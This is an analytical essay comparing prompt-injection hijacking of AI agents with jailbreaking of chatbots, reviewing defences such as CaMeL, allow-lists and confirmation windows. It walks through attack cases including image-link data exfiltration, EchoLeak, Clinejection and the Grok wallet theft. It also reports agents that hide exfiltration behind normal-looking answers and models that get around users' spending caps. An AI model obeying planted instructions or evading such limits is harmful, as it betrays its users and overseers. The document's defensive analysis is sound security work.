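| Examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |

A perplexity filter that scored short stretches of text separately would catch the padding trick. It would still miss readable attacks, which now work better than gibberish on agents. Neither the filter nor the paraphrasing depends on the attacker's goal, so both can interfere with a GCG suffix whether it is meant to break a refusal or force an exact output.

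Unlike these defences, a program that searches the output for "purple" and blocks any match enforces the rule perfectly whatever the prompt is, because it checks only the output.

Filtering is much harder for harmful content than for an exact output, because the definition of harmful is uncertain. Kim and colleagues used the program that scores a toxicity benchmark as a filter, and toxicity fell to zero for every model, but only as that program defines it. When they used HarmBench's classifier to filter answers to ordinary reading questions, it rejected 64.3% of the answers.

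### When software can filter a forced string

"Purple" is an easy case because the defender knows the forbidden string in advance. An attacker who forces a model to output a web address chooses the address privately, so a list of known malicious sites helps only until the attacker registers a new one.

Defenders know some targets. A company can block outputs that contain its own passwords or a long piece of its system prompt, at least if they appear word for word. In OpenAI's test with the phrase "access granted", a program could withhold the phrase until it had checked the secret condition itself, so the model's resistance to persuasion would matter much less.

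Listing the acceptable values is often easier than listing the forbidden ones. If an assistant needs to email only 40 colleagues, software can reject every other address without knowing anything about the attacker. This check is as certain as the search for "purple", but it doesn't prevent harm done through an approved address, for example if the attacker has the assistant tell one colleague another's salary.

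The need for exactness helps the defender here. Rewording or translation can get a forbidden answer past a filter for particular words, but the invoice thief can't reword an email address. However, a web address or command can be written in several ways that do the same thing, and a harmless-looking link can redirect to another site, so the filter should check the value the software will use rather than the model's raw text.

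Filtering is hardest when almost any value in a field could be correct. An assistant that pays bills regularly has to pay new accounts, so it can't be limited to a short list of approved numbers. Software could flag any number that appears in an email but not in the user's request, since it came from someone else. That would catch the thief's number, but it would also flag most real bills. The software therefore has to check whether the person who supplied the number had the right to do so, which it can't do by filtering the string alone.

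### Limiting what a call can do

A developer who assumes that some attacks will succeed can limit the damage they do. The simplest way is to withhold tools the agent doesn't need. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward an invoice, whatever an attacker gets it to write.

The agent may still leak information in other ways. To display an image from the web, a chat program sends a request to the image's address. If an attacker gets the model to write an image link with private text in the address, the attacker's server receives that text as soon as the program loads the image, even if the user clicks nothing. Blocking images from unapproved servers prevents this leak, even if the attacker gets the model to write the link every time.

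*CARI* (2026) lists several broader restrictions that researchers have built. Progent lets developers program which privileges an agent's tools have, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data as it moves through the agent and apply rules based on the labels.

Software can also ask the user to approve sensitive actions. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that they couldn't test it properly on AgentDojo, which is designed for agents that act at once. They suggest that training models to ask first may be an effective defence. Approval depends on the user noticing a wrong account number, perhaps after approving 50 correct ones. The approval window should show the actual recipient and amount, because an attack that changed the payment could also change the model's description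 of it.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes an agent decide what to do before it reads anything an outsider has written. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in today's email from the plumber, it decides which steps to take before it reads the email. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions.

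First, a planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
email   = find_email(sender="plumber@example.com", date="today")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name "email", without showing it to the planning model. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the account number and amount. This model has no tools, so a malicious email can at most make it return a wrong value.

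The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, it runs the developer's security policies, which are small functions that check the call, its arguments and their tags, then allow or deny the call.

CaMeL would have stopped the invoice thief in the original example, where the user asked only for a summary of the morning's email. The plan for that request contains no call to `send_email`, and the thief's message can't add one as long as the planning model never sees it.

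The plumber's bill is harder to protect. The plan already includes a payment, and the account number comes from the email. If a thief has altered the bill, the program runs as planned and pays the thief. Action deflection exploits the same weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models doesn't by itself guarantee protection against manipulated data. That protection has to come from a policy, such as one requiring the user to approve any account number taken from an email.

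*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically. Changing data that the system labels as untrusted can't affect any value that it treats as trusted. In the paper's example, an agent answers an email containing a planted instruction. The plan fixes the subject and body of the reply in advance, so the email can't change them. But the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from the email, so the address isn't trusted.

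### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands out work to several others. They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. With CaMeL on every agent, the average fell to 0.2%. On GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

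The researchers used no security policies, so nearly all of this improvement came from keeping planted text away from the planning models. But the attacks were not adaptive. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, and the researchers warn against treating that as general robustness. The design is a better reason for confidence than the 0.2%, because an attacker who finds more persuasive wording still can't get it to the planning model.

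In the successful attacks, text that one agent had treated as data reached another agent as an instruction. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept this text away from their planning models, but the coordinating agent included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

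Peters-Gill and colleagues had agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, with an interpreter that kept data out of the instructions. With this defence, none of the attacks succeeded.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered agents' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for these two models. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL's planning model has to write a program to handle a result it hasn't seen. This worked reasonably well only after the researchers added descriptions of every tool's output format.

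Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks on a shared to-do list, the agent can't plan them without reading the list, and anyone who can edit the list can add a task. Chen and colleagues object that such designs give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. The smaller losses on stronger models suggest that better planning can recover some of that flexibility, but not when the user wants an outsider's text to decide what the agent does.

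CaMeL and the other limits on actions do little to stop a user from getting forbidden information in a chat. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but here the user is the attacker. The model can answer without a tool call, and every allow-list has to permit showing text to the user. A confirmation window doesn't help, because the user would approve the answer he requested. These limits matter more when the user wants an agent to do something harmful, such as break into a computer, because the software can withhold the tools the agent would need.

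The table compares the defences against a user who wants a forbidden answer in a chat and an outsider who wants an agent to send or pay something:

| Defence | User seeking a forbidden answer | Outsider forcing an exact argument |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Blocks plain requests but often fails against jailbreaks | Little effect if the action looks ordinary |
| Harmful-content classifiers | Good results in human testing, though not unbreakable | Little effect if the action looks ordinary |
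| Meta-SecAlign | Not designed for this | Blocks most known attacks, but adaptive ones reached 96% |
| Perplexity filter | Catches gibberish, but padding or readable text can evade it | Same |
| Untrusted text as an image | No benefit, and may weaken refusals | Large benefit on some models, almost none on others |
| Filter for a known string | Easy to evade by changing the wording | Reliable if the defender knows the target |
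| List of approved destinations | No effect | Reliable unless an approved destination can do harm |
| User confirmation | No effect | Works if the user notices the wrong detail |
| CaMeL | No effect | Prevents added actions, but needs policies to catch altered arguments |

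## Is exact control the more dangerous kind in agents?

The argument that output forcing is the greater danger in agents has four premises:

1. Software carries out what an agent writes, often before anyone has read it.
2. The most profitable harms depend on a value that is right to the character, such as a destination, an account number or a command.
3. The victim is a user who did nothing wrong, whom the attacker reaches through planted content.
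4. Each step of the attack can look routine.

All four premises are largely true of some agents now in use, but only the one about profitable harms concerns exactness. The other three concern an outsider's control over what an agent does, so it isn't obvious that the four together support a conclusion about exact control.

### Software acts before anyone reads

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked LeChat, Mistral's chat assistant, using the image-link leak described earlier and no email or payment tool. The attack made the model pick personal details out of the conversation and put them in an image link to the attacker's server. The browser loaded the image, a single transparent pixel, and the user saw an empty reply.

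Fu and colleagues used a modified version of GCG on an open Mistral model to find an attack prompt that looked like gibberish. The prompt worked unchanged on LeChat, which probably ran a close relative of that model. The attacker's domain was still readable in the prompt, so the model could copy it. Fu and colleagues imagined a job applicant finding the prompt on a prompt-sharing site, advertised as a way to polish a cover letter.

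The link's punctuation and domain had to be exact. The usual token-forcing loss may hardly penalise a small slip there, although one slip ruins the attack, so Fu and colleagues counted that part of the target twice:

L(x) = −log P(y | c, x) − λ log P(s | c, x)

Here c is the conversation, x is the attack prompt, y is the whole link, s is the opening part that stays the same in every conversation, and λ sets how much extra weight s gets.

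In tests on LeChat with 25 conversations about jobs, visas and similar applications, the attack produced a correct link every time. About 70% of the terms in the link were personal details, and it captured 41% of the details in the conversations. A readable version of the same instruction produced a correct link only 44% of the time. When attacks failed, the model usually listed the keywords as plain text, which sent nothing. Even a correct link may not leak anything useful to a thief. On another product, ChatGLM, one prompt produced a correct link in 96% of conversations but leaked only a piece of the prompt itself.

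Fu and colleagues took no real user's data in the experiment. They reported the flaw on 9 September 2024, and four days later Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying external images.

Reading the agent's answers would have exposed few of the attacks in a later experiment, reported in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). A user asked an agent to summarise a web page containing planted text that told it to send a secret to the researchers' server. The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. Its final answer looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks.

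The server's address had to be exact, and the agent could copy it from the page. The agent followed more complicated instructions less reliably. When the planted text told it to send the secret in four pieces to avoid detection, it contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when told to send the secret whole. In some of the 185 runs, not all the pieces arrived.

This was a laboratory test on one 7-billion-parameter model, with the secret placed directly in the prompt, so the success rate is weak evidence about commercial agents. The mismatch between actions and answers probably applies more widely, because many agents make tool calls that their users don't see. In a smaller test of defences, a warning in the system prompt still let two thirds of the attacks through, while a list of approved domains stopped all 30.

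People are also approving fewer actions themselves. wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that since mid-August 2026 Claude Code has started by default in a mode where a safety classifier checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them, so a person may not review them.

### What a thief has to get right

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to give away cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Grok's wallet came from Bankr, a service that carries out transfers requested in posts. According to a statement by Bankr in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it,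 including Grok's.

The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, Grok issued a transfer instruction, and Bankr executed it. The instruction had to identify the right recipient, because the attacker would have gained nothing from a transfer to anyone else. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* relays a report that the attacker had first given the wallet a membership token that expanded its transfer permissions. It also reports that about 80% of the funds were returned after someone identified and contacted the attacker.

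Other criminals are trying to get agents to make payments. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, which closely match the invoice thief's plan. Most were addressed to financial controllers, and they contained fake invoices for around $88,000 and invisible instructions for any agent that read the inbox. Trent does not report that any payment was made.

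The same emails could fool either a person or an agent, so the fraudsters lost little by adding the hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with the same double purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

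These cases support the premise for theft, since stolen money or data has to reach the thief. They are weaker evidence about how much thieves earn this way, because only the Grok case involves a confirmed theft of money, and the attacker apparently kept about a fifth of it.

### Victims who did nothing wrong

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security built the attack in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions worded like an ordinary business request. This wording got the email past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put confidential text into an image link, which leaks the text without a click, as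 in the attack on LeChat.

Two other defences restricted the form of the link. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch pages from elsewhere. The attack therefore needed that link format, the approved service's address and the attacker's own address, but the stolen text could be anything.

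Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database listed it at 7.5.

The paper also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. Again, the exact part of the output was the destination. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or company. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used it against the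 public.

In all these designs, users can't protect themselves by behaving well. That differs from jailbreaking, but jailbreaking also has innocent victims. If the would-be embezzler gets his instructions, the money is lost by his employer, who may never have used the chatbot. Planted instructions make an assistant act against its own user, which may matter a lot for trust in these products, but that doesn't make the victim's loss any larger.

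Grok's case doesn't quite fit this premise either. The attacker sent Grok a message, as any user of X could, rather than hiding text in something Grok was reading for its owner.

### Every step can look routine

Cline makes an AI coding tool with more than five million installations. In December 2025 it added an agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports people post on the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the software put the report's title into the agent's prompt. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a title that presented installing a software package as a step the agent had to complete first. In every test on a copy of the project, the agent installed the package, which ran Khan's code.

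The installation command had to name the attacker's package exactly, and the agent could copy the name from the title. Once the agent ran the command, ordinary malicious code could carry out the rest of the attack without further help from the model. Khan showed how this code could spread through files shared between Cline's automated jobs and steal the credentials used to publish new versions.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, after Khan had published the findings, but deleted the wrong credential when replacing the exposed ones. On 17 February, someone used the exposed credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, which GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) describes as an unrelated, non-malicious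 package. Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours, revoked the credential and tightened its publishing process. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads.

Cline says that it found no malicious code in the altered version and that its code editor extensions were never affected. Nobody has proved that the credential was stolen through the agent, though Khan considers this the most obvious route. Whoever published the altered version could have included something much worse than OpenClaw.

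Coding agents install packages all the time, so this command would not have stood out. Researchers exploited the same kind of routine behavior in a demonstration reported in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026). Claude Code opened a hidden connection for an attacker while trying to fix an ordinary error in a project that contained no malicious code.

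Much of the public evidence consists of demonstrations like this. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In August, Zenity Labs showed that a planted email could take over a browser agent whose user had only asked it to sort the inbox. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) lists stolen files, hijacked accounts and purchases at the user's expense among the possible results. These demonstrations are good evidence that attacks are possible, but they don't show how often criminals succeed.

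### Harm without an exact string

Some attacks need no exact string. An outsider could make a company's agent delete whatever files it finds, or could promote a bad investment through slanted advice, and either could do more damage than the Grok thief did. Fu and colleagues considered indiscriminate deletion and hotel bookings easier goals than their own attack, which had to build a valid link from each user's conversation.

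Profitable attacks require an exact output only when money, data or control has to reach a particular place. A rival company can gain from sabotage, and a dishonest seller can profit from slanted advice, without dictating the agent's exact output. Thieves may still be more common than vandals, because vandalism is usually unprofitable.

A list of approved addresses can stop a thief who needs the agent to output a particular address. No simple check can detect a slanted summary, so an attacker who wants one, and doesn't need an exact string, may be harder to stop.

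### What permissions can and can't limit

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. If the software blocks unapproved payments over $200, the invoice thief can't take $88,000 in one payment. The harm from a forbidden answer isn't limited this way, because a user who gets working instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack can keep them, share them and use them against people who have never heard of the model. The limits on actions described earlier don't stop a chatbot from giving that answer.

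This is a strong reason to think refusal-breaking is worse, but it applies only when the answer tells the user something they couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. The embezzler could have learned to pad an expense report from another source, so the chatbot may have made little difference. A model that supplies a missing step in building a weapon could make an enormous difference, even if very few users ask for it and fewer still could carry it out.

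Permissions are also less reliable than the objection assumes. Cline had restricted what its agent's GitHub credential could do, and the only secret the agent could access directly was the key for using Claude. But the agent could also run commands, and Khan showed how an attacker could use that ability to reach software on millions of computers. In EchoLeak, data reached the attacker through an approved domain.

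An agent may also be able to change its own limits, and a spending cap limits losses only if the agent can't alter it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models got around users' policies and lifted spending caps. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* similarly says that Grok may have been doing what language models ordinarily do, while the system around it gave its output too much authority. The article lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as safeguards.

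Well-designed permissions limit the harm from hijacking an agent to what the agent controls. No comparable limit applies to the harm from a forbidden answer, so breaking a refusal can do more harm in the worst case if the model can provide dangerous information.

### When the user is the attacker

Agents also make refusal-breaking more dangerous, because a user who gets past a refusal can have the agent do the job instead of just explaining it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task required the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, and the harm score measures how much of the task it completed.

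| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |

The jailbreak was one fixed template, adapted from an attack on chatbots. Even without it, Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of requests and scored 82.2%. The jailbreak didn't make the agents noticeably less capable. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it didn't refuse, almost the same as on harmless versions of the tasks. These models date from 2024, and the tasks were fairly easy, so the scores don't measure what current agents would do in the real world.

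Many of these tasks need exact arguments as well as a broken refusal. In one, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a fake passport. The grading program checks that the email went to the forger's exact address, and a language model judges only whether the message asks for the passport. The user doesn't know the address, but the agent finds it on a web page, so breaking the refusal is enough to get a correct tool call.

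Jailbroken and hijacked agents differ mainly in whose interests they work against. Software acts on the output of both in the same way, and a jailbroken agent can also produce the exact characters needed. This weakens the argument for treating exact control as a separate and greater danger.

An outsider may also need to break a refusal, for example to have someone's assistant send threats to a particular person. But most of the attacks described above involve everyday actions, which agents seldom refuse.

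### Thirty tries or one

The would-be embezzler can keep rewording his request. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A low success rate per try therefore offers little protection against a patient user.

Assuming that attempts are independent probably overstates the benefit of repeating them. If the 5% means that a jailbreak always works on one request in twenty and never on the others, trying it 30 times is no better than trying it once. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a result between full independence and no benefit. When they took the best of five attempts with the same template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 65.1% to 79.7%. If 65.1% had been an independent chance of complete success, at least one of the five attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The score gives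 partial credit, so it isn't strictly a probability, but the difference suggests that the agent kept failing at the same parts of the same tasks. Changing the wording will probably work better than repeating it.

The invoice thief often gets only one blind try per victim, but he can practise on his own copy of the same assistant, as Khan did with Cline's. Some targets also allow repeated attempts. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists an account that posted a malicious report on Cline's project page on 28 January 2026, then opened and closed a series of test reports over the next few days.

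The thief can also send the same email to many people. With a 5% chance per victim, 30 victims give him the same 79% chance of at least one success as the user with 30 tries. He averages 1.5 successes and gains from each one, while the user gains little from getting the same answer again.

### An illustration of expected loss

A simple way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the number of exposures by the success rate and the average loss per success. An exposure is either one agent reading a planted email or one user trying up to 30 times to get a forbidden answer. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

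| Case | Exposures | Success rate | Average loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email, agent can pay $2,000 | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Planted email, agent can pay $200 | 10,000 | 1% | $200 | $20,000 |
| User wants help with petty fraud | 1,000 | 79% | $100 | $79,000 |
| User wants help with a weapon | 1,000 | 79% | $10,000 | $7,900,000 |

The $10,000 in the last row is the average cost per answer, assuming that one answer in 100,000 leads to a disaster costing $1 billion and the others do no harm.

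When the agent can pay $2,000, the planted emails cause more than twice as much loss as the help with petty fraud, even though they succeed far less often. The help with petty fraud would cause more loss if the limit were $200, or if a defence cut the thief's success rate below about 0.4%. The loss from planted emails depends just as much on the number of exposures, which will grow as more people let agents read their email.

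In the weapons case, the ranking depends almost entirely on the chance of a disaster. The 790 successful users would have to cause an average loss of about $253 each to match the $200,000 from the planted emails. A one-in-four-million chance that an answer leads to a $1 billion disaster would be enough to reach about that average. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, and two sensible people could easily choose estimates that rank the attacks differently.

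The average also doesn't show how differently the losses would arrive. The thief's 100 successes would produce a fairly steady stream of complaints, so the developer would learn that something was wrong. In the weapons case, more than 99% of the time no loss would occur, so a good record would be weak evidence of safety.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for agents that read text from strangers, can access money, private data or publishing credentials, and can send things to destinations that neither a person nor a fixed rule has approved. Copilot was such an agent before its fix, and so is an assistant that reads email and pays bills. For these agents, an outsider who controls one address or command is probably a more immediate threat to users than someone who breaks refusals. The attacks are practical, criminals have started trying them, and even a careful user can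 lose money or data.

Even when an attacker uses an agent to steal data, the danger comes mainly from the agent's authority and how easily an outsider can direct it. The thief needs an exact output and usually gets it by giving the model something to copy. If the developer lets the agent send data only to approved destinations that can't pass it on, the theft largely fails, but an outsider may still get the agent to delete files or slant its advice.

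The argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that has no tools and displays nothing from outside servers. An attacker can make it print an account number, but no software will act on that number, so forbidden answers are the greater concern. They may also be the greater concern for any model, including an agent, that could give substantial help with weapons or large cyberattacks. If a general assistant has that knowledge and also pays its users' bills, its developer has to defend against both attacks, using different methods for each.
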